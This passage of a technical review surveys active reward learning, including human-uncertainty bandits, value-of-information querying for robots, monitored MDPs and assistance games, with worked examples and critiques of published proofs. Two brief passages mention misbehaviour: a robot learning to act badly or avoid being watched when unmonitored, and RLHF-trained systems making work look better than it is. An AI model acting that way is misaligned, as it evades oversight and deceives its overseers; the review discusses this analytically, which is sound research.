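Freedman and colleagues state that, given enough simulations on each turn, ATS converges to the best possible action for the current belief. However, neither of the two results they cite proves this for POMCPOW. Silver and Veness proved convergence for POMCP, and the theorem from Sunberg and Kochenderfer concerns widening without weights, which converges to the wrong value. The missing proof probably matters little in practice, because a HUB with three items has only nine possible observations, three from pulls and six from questions. Plain POMCP could handle that many, and widening has almost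 no effect.

The paper does not bound how far ATS falls short with a limited number of simulations. Freedman and colleagues also argue that an agent that always pulls the best arm is the wrong benchmark, since no agent can know the best arm without asking. They would measure regret against the best policy that starts with the same belief and gives up reward to ask questions.

### What the simulations found

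Freedman and colleagues ran every method 25 times on each of 20 conference problems, for 1,000 turns per run. The problems had the same three professors but different relevance scores and mixes of papers. They compared ATS with naive inference at T = 50, 100 and 200, an agent that took random actions, and one that pulled random arms and never asked.

ATS earned the highest average discounted reward. It asked fewer questions than the naive methods at the start but kept asking occasionally throughout the run, and its final estimates of the relevance scores were much more accurate. ATS and the naive methods recommended the best conference about three times as often as the agent with random actions, which would choose it on one turn in six, and about twice as often as the agent with random arms, which would choose it on one turn in three. ATS and the naive methods therefore chose it on roughly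 half to two-thirds of turns.

The naive baselines were easy to beat, partly because of the discount factor. The table shows the expected discounted totals in the conference example with γ = 0.99, assuming each naive method knew the best conference by the end of its exploring phase.

| Method | Share of total weight spent exploring | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Best conference from the start | 0% | 660 |
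| Random arms, no questions | – | 513 |
| Naive, T = 50 | 39% | 501 |
| Naive, T = 100 | 63% | 404 |
| Naive, T = 200 | 87% | 311 |
| Random actions | – | 257 |

Even with perfect learning, all three naive methods would earn less than an agent that pulls arms at random. A much better baseline would be to ask Professor 3 roughly ten questions, try each conference a few times and then commit to one. Freedman and colleagues did not test a baseline like this, so their experiment shows that ATS beats long, poorly targeted exploration, but not how much it gains over a short, sensible schedule.

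It is also unclear how the naive methods found the best conference so often with answers from Professor 2. The best conference was first on the list in every problem, so a program that settled ties in favour of the first arm would sometimes have been right by accident. This explanation is only a guess, and the actual parameters may have differed from the published ones.

Another comparison tested two versions of ATS, one in which the agent chose which professor to ask and one in which it could only decide whether to ask and got a professor at random. The agent that chose its professor earned more throughout. The agent given random professors pulled all three arms about equally often and typically failed to find the best one.

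The size of this difference reflects the choice of professors. Professor 1 answers at random and Professor 2 almost at random, so a professor picked at random is right only about two-thirds of the time. If the agent doesn't know who answered, and both orders of a pair seem equally likely, one answer gives about 0.08 bits of information, compared with 1 bit from Professor 3. The result shows that an agent should avoid useless teachers, but it is weaker evidence about annotators who are all fairly good, because the agent would gain less by choosing among them.

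Freedman and colleagues also varied the price of a question. They charged 1, 2 and 3 units for the three professors, with the highest price for the most accurate, and multiplied these prices by a common factor. As the factor rose, ATS asked less often, as a sensible agent should. It also took longer to find the best conference, and its total reward fell slightly.

### Testing vaccines

The other experiment models a Covid-19 vaccine trial. The arms are Vaccine A, Vaccine B and no vaccine, and the items are the patient's resulting symptoms. The utility is 8 for no symptoms, 3 for a cough and 0.5 for a fever. Vaccine A leaves 90% of patients without symptoms and 10% with a cough, so its expected utility is 7.5. The expected utility is 5.75 for Vaccine B and 5.0 for no vaccine. The teachers are a symptom survey, an antigen test and an RT-PCR test, which is a laboratory test for the virus's genetic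 material. Freedman and colleagues ran each method 25 times on this one problem, again for 1,000 turns.

The agent that chose arms at random and never tested earned slightly more on average than ATS. It could not learn which vaccine was best, whereas ATS gave Vaccine A more and more often. The naive methods also found the best vaccine but did more tests than they needed. (In the 2023 version, Freedman and colleagues nevertheless listed naive inference with T = 50 among the methods that performed well.)

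Freedman and colleagues count this as a success for ATS because a trial should both protect its participants and identify the best vaccine. That is a reasonable view of trials, but a HUB's objective is only the discounted sum of utilities, which doesn't include identifying the best vaccine. By that measure, ATS did worse than a policy that learns nothing. Never testing is one of the policies available to ATS, so an exact planner would do at least as well on average. Either the search was too inexact or 25 runs were too few to tell the two methods apart.

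Better plans existed. If γ is again 0.99, choosing arms at random earns about 608. By a rough calculation, an agent that spent ten turns on RT-PCR tests, tried each arm ten times and then chose only the best one would earn about 640.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the random agent did well because it avoided expensive tests. With the costs in their table, however, fees were a small part of the loss from testing. An RT-PCR test has a fee of 0.31, while the turn it uses is worth about 6.1 to an agent that picks arms at random. The agent loses that turn because it can take only one action per turn, whereas in a real trial, testing one participant does not stop anyone from vaccinating another.

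The inputs also contain two errors. Freedman and colleagues estimate that a survey costs $1.20 (ten minutes at the US federal minimum wage), an antigen test $42 and an RT-PCR test $62. They state that they multiplied these prices by 0.05, but the costs in their table fit a factor of 0.005. The second error, already apparent for the antigen test, is that they did not divide the log-odds of each test's sensitivity by the utility gap when calculating β. The table below divides by 7.5, the utility gap between the best and worst symptoms.

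| Test | Sensitivity implied by β | Published β | Accuracy that β gives at a gap of 7.5 | β after dividing by 7.5 | Published cost | Cost with a factor of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 59% | 0.36 | 94% | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Antigen | 79% | 1.32 | 99.995% | 0.176 | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| RT-PCR | 93% | 2.54 | nearly 100% | 0.339 | 0.31 | 3.1 |

The model treats a survey that detects 59% of infections as a teacher that is right 94% of the time, and it sets the cost of testing close to zero. Both errors make testing look better than it would with the real data, yet ATS still earned no more than the agent that never tested.

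Sensitivity is also the wrong basis for β, because it is the share of infected people whom a test detects, while β should reflect how often the test picks a healthy patient over an infected one. If a test misses the infection and correctly clears the healthy patient, both results are negative, and a guess between the two patients is right half the time. An antigen test with 79% sensitivity and no false positives would therefore pick the healthy patient about 89% of the time. The study is best read as a demonstration that the HUB can represent a problem in which the teachers are instruments, and it is not a sound basis for deciding how much testing a trial needs.

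### The two bounds on the number of questions

Freedman and colleagues also offer an upper and a lower bound on the number of questions an agent needs. Neither proof works.

Theorem 4.3 is the upper bound. It supposes that the agent needs r correct answers to learn the utilities and that p is the lowest probability of a correct answer, over all teachers and pairs. It then states that, for confidence κ, the number of questions t is at most

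r(1 − p)/(pκ).

With r = 10, p = 0.8 and κ = 0.95, the bound is 2.6 questions, but ten correct answers require at least ten questions. Raising the confidence also lowers the bound, when it should raise it.

The proof goes wrong before it applies Markov's inequality. It lets X follow a negative binomial distribution with mean r(1 − p)/p, so X counts the wrong answers before the r-th correct one but leaves out the correct answers themselves. It then requires Pr(X = t) to be at least κ, but this is the probability of exactly t wrong answers, not the probability that t questions are enough. Markov's inequality correctly gives Pr(X ≥ t) ≤ E[X]/t, which also bounds Pr(X = t), but a bound on Pr(X = t) doesn't show how many questions are enough.

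A repaired version applies Markov's inequality to the total number of questions, which has mean r/p. The probability of needing t or more questions is then at most r/(pt), so r/(p(1 − κ)) questions are enough for confidence κ. In the example this bound is 250, which is correct but very loose, since an exact calculation gives 16.

Theorem 4.4 is the lower bound, on the number of questions needed to get a correct answer about every pair at least once. For a single pair, the proof starts from the condition

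(1 − p)ᵗ p ≥ κ,

takes logarithms and divides by log(1 − p). That logarithm is negative, so the inequality should change direction, and the proof leaves it as it was. The published bound, after multiplying by the number of pairs, is

t ≥ log(κ/p) N(N − 1) / (2 log(1 − p)).

With three items, p = 0.8 and κ = 0.95, the lower bound on the number of questions is −0.32. The bound is false for very low confidence. At κ = 0.01, it requires about eight questions for the three pairs, although three questions would produce three correct answers about half the time.

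Changing the sign would not rescue the theorem, because the starting condition is also wrong. The left side is the probability of t wrong answers followed by a correct one. The probability of at least one correct answer in t attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ, so a single pair needs

t ≥ log(1 − κ)/log(1 − p),

which is 1.86 in the example, or two questions in practice. If the agent could ask about each of the three pairs until it got a correct answer, six questions in total would be enough with at least 95% confidence. But no agent could follow this procedure, because it cannot tell which answers are correct.

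The definition of p is a problem in both theorems. Freedman and colleagues write that p is above 0.5 if at least one teacher has a positive β and at least one pair of items differs in utility. But p is the lowest accuracy, so a single random teacher, such as Professor 1 in their example, or a single tied pair brings it down to 0.5. Their condition would be enough if p were the highest accuracy.

A deeper problem is that counting correct answers cannot measure how well the agent knows the size of a gap, which an error-free teacher never reveals. The standard error above is a better guide. To estimate a gap with a standard error of ε, the agent needs about

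1 / (β²ε²P(1 − P))

answers about that pair. For a gap of 2 and an ε of 0.5, that is about 38 answers from a teacher with β = 1 and about 160,000 from one with β = 0.01. It is a large-sample approximation, not a guarantee.

None of this affects ATS or the experiments, which do not use the bounds. The HUB-POMDP is sound once the sign of f is settled, and naive inference converges under the conditions given above.

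### What the model leaves out

Freedman and colleagues deliberately chose problems in which learning the utility function is harder than acting on it. With only three arms, the agent has little to plan once it knows the items' utilities. Fine-tuning a language model is also a hard optimisation problem, which the experiments do not address. The state spaces were also small and discrete. With five items instead of three, the grid described earlier would grow from 287 million states to about 100 trillion. However, an agent that stored its beliefs about U and each arm separately would need only about 103,000 probabilities.

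All the teachers in the experiments were simulated and followed the choice rule that ATS assumes, so the experiments did not test how ATS performs with people who don't follow it. ATS also received each teacher's β. Freedman and colleagues note that one could add β to the hidden state instead of estimating it beforehand, but this would make the problem larger.

The model also cannot represent teachers with different values. If two professors wanted different things for the student, ATS would attribute their disagreement to error.

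The random choice of questions may be the easiest of these limits to remove. Freedman and colleagues point out that a designer can replace the query profile with a better way of choosing pairs. In the conference problem, a particular pair takes three questions on average to come up. With 20 types of paper there are 190 pairs, so it would take 190 questions on average, and the agent would lose a turn on each.

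## Asking while the task is under way

Pulling an arm in a HUB does not affect the agent's next choice. But when a robot carries a parcel down a corridor, each step changes its situation and the value of asking a question. Suppose the parcel belongs in one of two equally likely rooms at the far end, and delivering it is worth 10. In the corridor, the robot should keep walking whichever room is right, so an answer would not change its next action. At the doors, it has to choose. If entering the wrong room and turning back reduces that value by 4, a guess is worth 8 on average, and an error-free answer adds 2. If the doors lock behind the robot, a guess is worth only 5 on average, so the answer adds 5.

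### The value of a question at one state

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, turn this into a rule for robots. Before the robot starts work, they train it on many possible tasks, each with its own reward function. The training produces *Q-values*, where Q(s, a; ω) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for task ω. The robot does not know ω, so it keeps a belief over the tasks and takes the action with the highest Q-value averaged over that belief.

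At any step it can also ask a person to compare two actions it could take next. The person answers by the Boltzmann rule, with Q-values in place of utilities. The EVOI of a question at state s is

EVOI = Σᵣ P(r) maxₐ E[Q(s, a; ω) | r] − maxₐ E[Q(s, a; ω)],

where r is the answer. The robot finds the pair of actions with the highest EVOI and asks about it if the value exceeds a threshold c.

The formula printed in the paper instead takes the maximum before the average, as E[maxₐ Q(s, a; ω)], which makes the EVOI of every question exactly zero. This expectation is the expected reward of a robot that already knows the task, and no question can change it on average because the expected posterior equals the prior. The robots in the experiments did ask questions, so the program presumably averages before taking the maximum.

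Because the person compares long-run values, answers are more reliable when those values differ more. With β = 0.5, a person asked about the two doors answers correctly 88% of the time if the robot can turn back and 99% of the time if the doors lock. The question is worth about 1.5 in the first case and 4.9 in the second.

Myers and colleagues point out two errors in their own calculation. First, the Q-values assume that the robot will know the task from the next step on, which is the QMDP assumption again. In the parcel example, the robot values the wrong door at 6 because it expects to realise its mistake and turn back. If nobody tells it, it will leave the parcel in the wrong room, so the question at the doors is worth 5, not the calculated 2. Second, the calculation is myopic.

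They suggest that these errors may cancel. If the robot is going to be unsure later, EVOI will be high then and the robot will ask, so its optimism is roughly justified. This works only if somebody will be there to answer. Suppose the only person in the building is standing in the corridor. The robot would walk on whatever the answer, so the EVOI there is zero. It therefore passes the person without asking, guesses at the doors and loses 5 on average. A planner that solved the whole POMDP would ask in the corridor.

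### Grids, cars and a robot arm

Myers and colleagues compared the rule with two others. In both, the learner asks about the two actions that look best. It asks at random moments under one rule, and when the variance of the best action's Q-value is high under the other.

In the simplest tests, a simulated agent had to find an unknown goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares with walls and lava. In all three layouts, once c fell below about 0.0012, the agent scored above 0.5 and asked 5 to 10 questions. The variance rule did worse than asking at random because it has the agent ask when it is very unsure where the goal is, even if its next move hardly matters.

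In a driving simulator, the agent had to learn a driver's preferences for lanes, speed, acceleration and following distance. With simulated drivers, the EVOI rule scored higher than the other two methods and used fewer questions. Then 22 people each supervised five drives per method without knowing which method was which. The table gives the averages, with ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | EVOI | Variance | Random |
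|---|---|---|---|
| "Asked at the important decision points" | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Questions repeated from the step before | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

The EVOI rule beat random asking on all five of people's ratings, but its lead over the variance rule was statistically significant on only one, about asking at important points. The lane figures have standard errors of 5 to 10 percentage points, so they don't show which method did better. The variance rule was also a weak baseline, since about 80% of its questions repeated the previous one. A version that never asked the same question twice in a row would have been a fairer test.

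In the last experiment, a robot arm pushed an object to a goal that only the expert knew. The EVOI rule again performed best in simulation, with fewer questions. A real arm then pushed a cup to its goal, but a simulated expert answered the questions, and the team used only starting positions from which the method had already succeeded in simulation. This test shows that the movements carry over to a real arm but adds little evidence about the questions.

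All these experiments assume instant answers. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 50 metres while its driver thinks for two seconds, and the gap in the next lane may close in that time. Myers and colleagues propose predicting EVOI several steps ahead, so the person has time to reply. This would also help the parcel robot, which could foresee the choice at the doors while still in the corridor.

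### Paying to see the reward

A teacher might tell the agent how well it has just done instead of comparing actions. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a 2016 workshop, studies an agent that picks an action at each step and decides whether to pay a fee c to see the reward. It receives the reward either way. The answer is a number, so it reveals the level and scale of the rewards, which comparisons do not determine. But the agent can ask only about what it is doing now, so it has to go to a distant state to learn about it.

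Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial of two treatments in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. At some point another evaluation is not worth £5,000, but an ordinary bandit algorithm does not take that price into account.

In a bandit with a known number of turns, the best agent pays for a while and then never again. If it declines to pay on one turn, it faces the next with the same information and less time to use it, so paying is worth less. This argument doesn't apply to a HUB, because each pull shows an item. The agent can learn that an arm yields mostly cherries, which may make a question about cherries worth asking when it wasn't before. The worst-case regret of the paying agent grows as T^(2/3), as in the fruit problem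 with noisy answers.

When actions lead from state to state, the best agent may ask about rewards in some states and not in others. Krueger and colleagues note that some states are unavoidable, such as the starting position in chess, so the reward for being there cannot favour one way of playing over another. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small worlds. In *Late Fork* the agent follows a single path until it reaches a choice between two actions, and only the rewards at that choice are worth asking about. In *Early Fork* the choice comes at the start, and the agent then follows one branch for several steps. Every reward along both branches affects which branch is better, so all of them are worth asking about. An agent that asked wherever it was uncertain would behave the same way in both worlds.

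The agent can also learn where its actions lead without asking a teacher, so it may do best to explore the map first and save its paid questions for the places where routes divide.

### Rules that never ask

Most exploration rules from ordinary reinforcement learning fail here. An *optimistic* agent acts as if the best rewards it considers plausible were the true ones. But under any fixed set of rewards, asking to see one only subtracts c from the return, so the agent never asks and never finds out that it was wrong. Thompson sampling fails for the same reason, since it also acts on a single reward function. An agent that learns the average return of each action by trial and error soon learns not to ask, because "act and ask" always returns c less than "act". The algorithm from Ji and colleagues is also optimistic, but it avoids this problem by using a separate test of uncertainty to decide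 when to request a label.

Myopic EVOI can also fail, as it did with the two flats. Suppose one arm is known to succeed 70% of the time, and the other's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. One observed success raises the estimate for the unknown arm to only 67%, but two in a row raise it to 75%. If a success is worth 1, the fee is 2 and 1,000 pulls remain, the agent does better to watch the unknown arm once, watch it again if it succeeds, and switch to it after two successes. This plan gains about 13 on average, net of fees. A myopic agent never starts it because no single observation would change which arm it prefers.

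Krueger and colleagues have the agent estimate how many observations in a row it would need before a different arm looked best. The agent requests an observation only if the total fee for that many is below a multiple of the loss it expects from committing to the current best arm now. In simulations with 10,000 turns and fees of 2 or 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance held up better when the fee changed.

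### Rules that ask too much

For tasks with many states, Krueger and colleagues also tried a rule based on the value of information. The agent estimates how much a perfect knowledge of one reward would improve each episode (VOI), and pays to see that reward

N = kE × VOI / c

times, where E is the number of episodes left and k is a constant. An unavoidable state has a VOI of zero, so the agent never pays there. In a test world shaped like a long Y, where only the two end states were worth a fee, this rule did better than rules that treated all states alike.

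In a world shaped like a chain, it earned more reward but ended up with less after fees. This is partly because setting k = 1 makes the total fee, Nc, equal to E × VOI, so the agent plans to spend on observations everything that perfect knowledge would be worth. N also grows in proportion to the time left, whereas in the worst-case calculation for bandits the best number of questions grows only as the 2/3 power of time. Krueger and colleagues suggest a smaller k. With a fee of 10, an agent that never paid did remarkably well in the chain, probably because it started with an optimistic view of the rewards.

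Schulze and Evans use planning instead of a formula, treating the agent's belief as part of the state and searching a tree of simulated futures, much as POMCP does. The existing algorithm, BAMCP, hardly ever asked, because its rollouts did not use what a simulated observation had revealed. Their version, BAMCP++, finishes each simulation with a simple learner that learns from the simulated rewards. It also runs several rollouts before it expands a branch, so that one unlucky result does not rule out asking.

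One test of BAMCP++ used two arms that succeeded 20% and 80% of the time, with a fee of 0.5. BAMCP++ came close to the best possible result with more than 15 turns, but with fewer it paid the fee too rarely. At 15 turns, it still wrongly estimated that not paying was better, even after 100,000 simulations.

A short calculation gives the right answer. Under the agent's prior, each arm has a mean of 0.5, and one observed success or failure moves that to 0.75 or 0.25. The agent can then keep the arm after a success or switch after a failure, so later pulls are worth 0.625 on average instead of 0.5. With 15 turns, asking once gains 14 × 0.125 − 0.5 = 1.25, and asking is worthwhile with as few as six turns. Myopic EVOI, which failed in the example with the 70% arm, works here because the agent starts with no knowledge of either arm. The tree search has to estimate the same gain from noisy simulations,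 most of which make poor use of the information.

The table shows average total returns on larger problems. Under "First-N", the agent asks on the first N visits to each combination of state and action. The mind-changing rule is a version of Krueger and colleagues' rule. The maximum return is 30 for Late Fork and 50 for Early Fork.

| Problem | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
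| 25 random problems, 5 states each | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

In a smaller version of Late Fork, BAMCP++ asked at the fork and never on the forced steps, as it should. It fell behind on the long, 250-step version of Early Fork because the same number of simulations had to cover a far larger search tree. First-N asks indiscriminately, but over 50 episodes it has time to earn back the query fees. The mind-changing rule asked far too often unless Schulze and Evans tuned it for each problem, as they did for this table.

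### When the teacher may be out

In active reinforcement learning, an agent that accepts a penalty for asking always gets an answer. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its example is a household robot whose owner is sometimes out and whose rooms are only partly covered by sensors. The paper adds a *monitor* to the MDP, with its own states, actions and rewards. The monitor determines whether the robot sees the reward for what it just did. The monitor's state might be "owner at home", its actions might include pressing a button to call for feedback, and its reward might be a penalty for asking.

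The monitor affects only what the robot sees. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, the spill is just as bad and still counts towards the robot's total. A robot that treated missing feedback as a reward of zero could learn that spills are fine in unwatched rooms, or that it should avoid being watched. A robot that models the monitor separately can work out that it should try unfamiliar things while the owner is at home and be cautious at other times. The parcel robot needed the same kind of reasoning in the corridor.

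Parisi and colleagues' model is close to a POMDP. A Bayesian agent can include the unknown reward function in a hidden state, as Boutilier did, and the monitor then becomes part of the observation function. Parisi and colleagues distinguish the two because the robot can see the state of the world and lacks only the reward.

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how an optimistic agent fails when it can't always see its rewards. A corridor has a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end, and the agent sees what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. At first the agent has the same high estimate for both coins. It collects the near one without seeing its reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate. It keeps collecting the small coin and never pushes the button.

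Their alternative separates exploring from earning reward. At each step t, the agent finds the state-action pair it has tried least often and counts its tries, n. If log(t)/n is above a threshold, the agent heads for that pair by the quickest route it has learned. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best. Since log(t) grows slowly, the share of time spent exploring falls to zero, but the agent still tries everything infinitely often, including the button. They prove that the agent's behaviour converges to the best policy if it can get from any state to any other and can, in some way, observe every reward.

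The experiments used small grid worlds with five monitors. One monitor hid rewards at random. Others deducted 0.2 from the agent's reward for an answer, while the large coin was worth 1. In one of these, the agent could choose among several experts, but only one, picked at random, was available at a time. Over 100 runs per setting, the proposed method was the only one that found the best policy in the great majority of runs in every world. Pure optimism was ideal when rewards were visible and actions were predictable, but it failed once half the non-zero rewards were hidden.

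These results measure how good the learned policy is when the agent stops exploring. They leave out the fees and lost rewards during exploration, so they are closer to measuring simple regret than cumulative regret. The exploration rule doesn't take into account the size of the fee or the time left, and it sends the agent to states it would reach anyway as readily as to states where its choice affects where it goes next. An agent that has to earn rewards while it learns would pay for many answers it can't use.

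Later work removes some of these limits. Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the first bound on performance after a finite amount of experience. When the agent can never observe some rewards, their algorithm converges to a policy that is best in the worst case. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, replace the tables of earlier work with function approximation, so that an agent can apply what it learned in monitored states to unmonitored ones. If such an inference is wrong, no feedback in the unmonitored state will correct it. The experiments in *Beyond Optimism* do not cover a teacher who makes mistakes, because the monitor shows either the exact reward or nothing.

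### The assistance game

Unlike a monitor, which is a fixed process, a person who wants the task done well will often help without being asked. An *assistance game* models this person as a second player. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a parameter θ. Both players see the state, but only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) calls the basic version, with one human and one robot, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*.

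If the human follows a fixed policy π(a_H | s, θ), the robot faces a POMDP. The hidden part of the state is θ, which never changes. When the robot takes action a_R, it sees the human's action and the next state s′ with probability

π(a_H | s, θ) T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R),

where T is the transition function of the world. Its reward is the average of r over the human's possible actions. Since T does not depend on θ, it cancels from Bayes' rule, and the update is

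P(θ | a_H) ∝ π(a_H | s, θ) P(θ).

Everything the human does is evidence about θ, whether or not the robot asked for it. A question is a robot action that leads to a state in which the human's possible actions are answers. If the human chooses among the answers by the Boltzmann rule, the robot updates its belief about θ as it would for any Boltzmann-rational teacher.

### What a planning assistant does

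Suppose a user wants a room painted either blue or green, with equal probability. The robot must sand the walls for two hours and then paint for one. The right colour is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, and each hour until the room is finished subtracts 1. The user is out for the first two hours.

If the robot picks a colour itself, it finishes after three hours and its expected reward is 5 − 3 = 2. If it waits to learn the colour before it starts, it finishes after five hours and gets 10 − 5 = 5. If it sands the walls first and asks when the user comes home, it gets 10 − 3 = 7. A system that learns the reward function in one phase and acts in the next cannot get more than 5, because it cannot start sanding until it knows the colour, even though the sanding is the same for both colours.

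If the only paint in the house is blue and the shops are shut, the robot should not ask about colour, however unsure it is of the answer.

The robot can also prepare for an answer it does not yet have. Suppose there is no paint in the house, the shop closes before the user returns, and a second tin costs 1. Buying both colours is then worth 7 − 1 = 6, while buying only one is worth 2. A QMDP robot would also buy both, but only because it assumes that it will soon know the colour. It would therefore buy both even if the user were away for the week, when the second tin would be a waste of money.

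Sanding first, skipping useless questions and buying both tins are all part of the best policy for the POMDP, as long as the robot's model includes when the user will be back, so the robot needs no special rule for asking.

### A person who teaches on purpose

The reduction to a POMDP holds the human's policy fixed. But a person who knows the robot is watching may act differently to teach it. Suppose a user is equally likely to prefer mild, medium or hot food, and the robot will order 20 dinners after seeing what the user has for lunch. The choices at lunch are a mild curry, a hot curry and a salad. A user who thinks only about lunch picks the curry that suits them, and one who likes medium food picks either curry at random. After seeing the user pick the mild curry, the robot gives mild a probability of 2/3, so on average it gets 13.3 of the 20 dinners right.

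Now suppose that users who like medium food choose the salad as a signal, although they enjoy it less, and the robot knows this. Each lunch identifies one taste, so the robot gets all 20 dinners right. If the salad is worse than a curry by the value of one dinner, users give up a third of a dinner on average and gain 6.7 dinners. A robot trained to imitate the lunches would learn to order salad for the users who like medium food.

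Hadfield-Menell argues that such teaching can make assistance substantially more efficient than methods such as imitation learning. Such teaching also makes the problem harder to define, because the user's best way to teach and the robot's best way to interpret what it sees depend on each other. The solution is a pair of policies, each the best response to the other, and Hadfield-Menell describes algorithms that adapt standard POMDP methods to find such pairs.

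A pair of policies works only if the user and the robot both follow the same pair. If the robot reads each lunch as signaling a different taste from the one the user meant, it gets every dinner wrong, whereas ordering at random would get a third of them right. Hadfield-Menell finds the same risk in a bandit problem where the human is still learning which arm is best and uses their choices only to send messages to the robot. The two can learn as well as possible if they share a code, but they can do arbitrarily badly if their codes don't match. A person who acts for themselves teaches the robot less, but the robot needs fewer assumptions to learn from them.

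In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) aim to make assistance games a practical alternative to RLHF for training AI assistants. RLHF can give a system an incentive to deceive, because a system trained to win approval may gain by making its work look better than it is. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward is the user's actual utility, so a misleading impression does not increase it by itself. But Laidlaw and colleagues observe that researchers had explored these games only in simple settings, in part because larger ones require solving intractable decision problems under uncertainty. The painting robot has only two possible goals to consider, while an assistant that helps to write a program or design a house has far too many to list, and each action by the user changes the probability of all of them.

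## When a bandit model is enough and when it is not

A Bayesian bandit is a POMDP. Its hidden state is the arms' payoff distributions, which never change, and each pull gives the agent a noisy observation of them. A contextual bandit adds to the state a visible context that changes every round regardless of what the agent does. A designer who chooses a bandit model therefore assumes that some simplifications do no harm, and the dispute is about which ones are safe.

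Almost any querying problem can be modeled as a POMDP. Ijju claims that every active querying algorithm is a policy in some POMDP, and supports this with a survey of query types and no experiments. Even if the claim is true, knowing that a problem is a POMDP doesn't help a designer decide when solving the POMDP is worth the effort.

Bandit problems can also be hard to solve. If every pull either succeeds or fails, the agent's belief depends only on how many successes and failures it has seen on each arm. Krueger and colleagues note that with K arms and n turns the number of possible beliefs grows as n²ᴷ, which they call completely prohibitive in practice. Two arms and 1,000 turns give about 42 billion. Standard bandit algorithms are fast because they skip the calculation over all these beliefs, which they can do because pulling arms produces information anyway.

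### Two arms under both models

Suppose arm A is worth 5 on every step. Arm B is worth either 8 on every step or 0 on every step, with equal probability, so a pull of B is worth 4 on average. Let p be the probability that B is worth 8, and let V_N(p) be the most the agent can expect from its last N steps. If the agent sees its rewards, one pull of B reveals the truth, and

V_N(p) = max { 5 + V_{N−1}(p), 8p + p V_{N−1}(1) + (1 − p) V_{N−1}(0) }.

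With N steps remaining, trying B first yields an expected 4 + 6.5(N − 1), because half the time the agent then keeps B at 8 per step and half the time it returns to A at 5. Staying with A yields 5N. Trying B is better when at least two steps remain (10.5 against 10 for N = 2). The bandit and POMDP models give the same result because the calculation is the same in both.

If the rewards are hidden, pulling B leaves the belief unchanged and the second term becomes 8p + V_{N−1}(p). B looks worse than A on every step, so the agent never tries it. To learn about B, the agent needs a separate action, asking a teacher, which uses one step and earns no reward. With a perfect teacher, the expected total is 6.5(N − 1), compared with 5N for always choosing A. Asking is therefore better when at least five steps remain: with five steps the totals are 26 and 25, and with four they are 19.5 and 20.

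Suppose the teacher is right 80% of the time and the agent may ask only once. If the teacher recommends B, the agent takes B and expects 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 per step. If the teacher recommends A, the agent takes A and gets 5 per step. The average is 5.7. Asking uses one of the N remaining steps, so it yields 5.7(N − 1) on average, which exceeds the 5N from always taking A when N is at least 9 (45.6 against 45 at N = 9).

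Allowing more questions does not lower that threshold, but it makes a planner act differently from a myopic agent. After one answer in favour of B, a second question followed by a final choice would raise the average from 6.4 to 6.72, which makes up for the lost step only if at least 22 steps remain. A planner would ask again with as few as 17 steps left, because it can ask a third time if the two answers conflict. The gain from planning is small, though, at about 2 on a total of 128 with 20 steps left.

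A designer could instead add "ask" to an ordinary bandit as a third arm with a reward of 0, but an algorithm that ranks arms by their rewards would never choose it. Krueger and colleagues point out that no *index* rule, which scores each arm without reference to the others, can work when the agent must give up reward to get information. Suppose a further arm, D, is worth 12 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. If A is worth 5, a perfect answer about B adds an average of 1.5 to the reward at each later step, and one about D adds 0.7. If A is worth 7.5, the gains are 0.25 and 0.45, so the agent should ask about D instead.

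### The case for a bandit

When contexts arrive independently, the agent only needs to plan how it learns. When feedback comes with the action, it also loses little by learning. In the visible version, trying B loses 1 unit on average compared with A, while asking loses 5.

A bandit model can include a fee for asking questions. This is the bandit side's reply to supporters of the POMDP, who can object that feedback often does not come with the action and that asking for it is not free. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) takes online recommendation as its motivating case, since users may give a rating only when prompted and frequent prompts are intrusive. In each round, the learner sees a context, plays one of K arms, and can pay a fee c per arm to see the scores of any arms, including ones it did not play. Regret counts both the fees and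 the lost reward.

If the losses can change arbitrarily over T rounds, both algorithms keep regret to about (cKd)^(1/3) T^(2/3), where d is the number of context features. If the losses have fixed averages and one arm is clearly best in every context, the learner soon becomes confident and rarely pays, and regret grows only logarithmically or as a power of the logarithm. The learner doesn't have to know in advance which case applies.

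These guarantees do not carry over directly to an agent that asks for comparisons. They assume that the learner observes unbiased numerical scores, which reveal the level of the rewards. They also assume that it knows the exact distribution of contexts and how much reward it loses by asking. An agent that gives up a turn to ask loses the reward it would have earned on that turn, which depends on the utility function it is still learning.

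*Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (2021) instead gives the learner a strict budget of reward queries in linear bandits and reinforcement learning. A budget suits a developer who has already paid for 10,000 labels, because leaving some unused saves no money. A penalty for each question is a better fit when the questions annoy the person the agent is trying to help.

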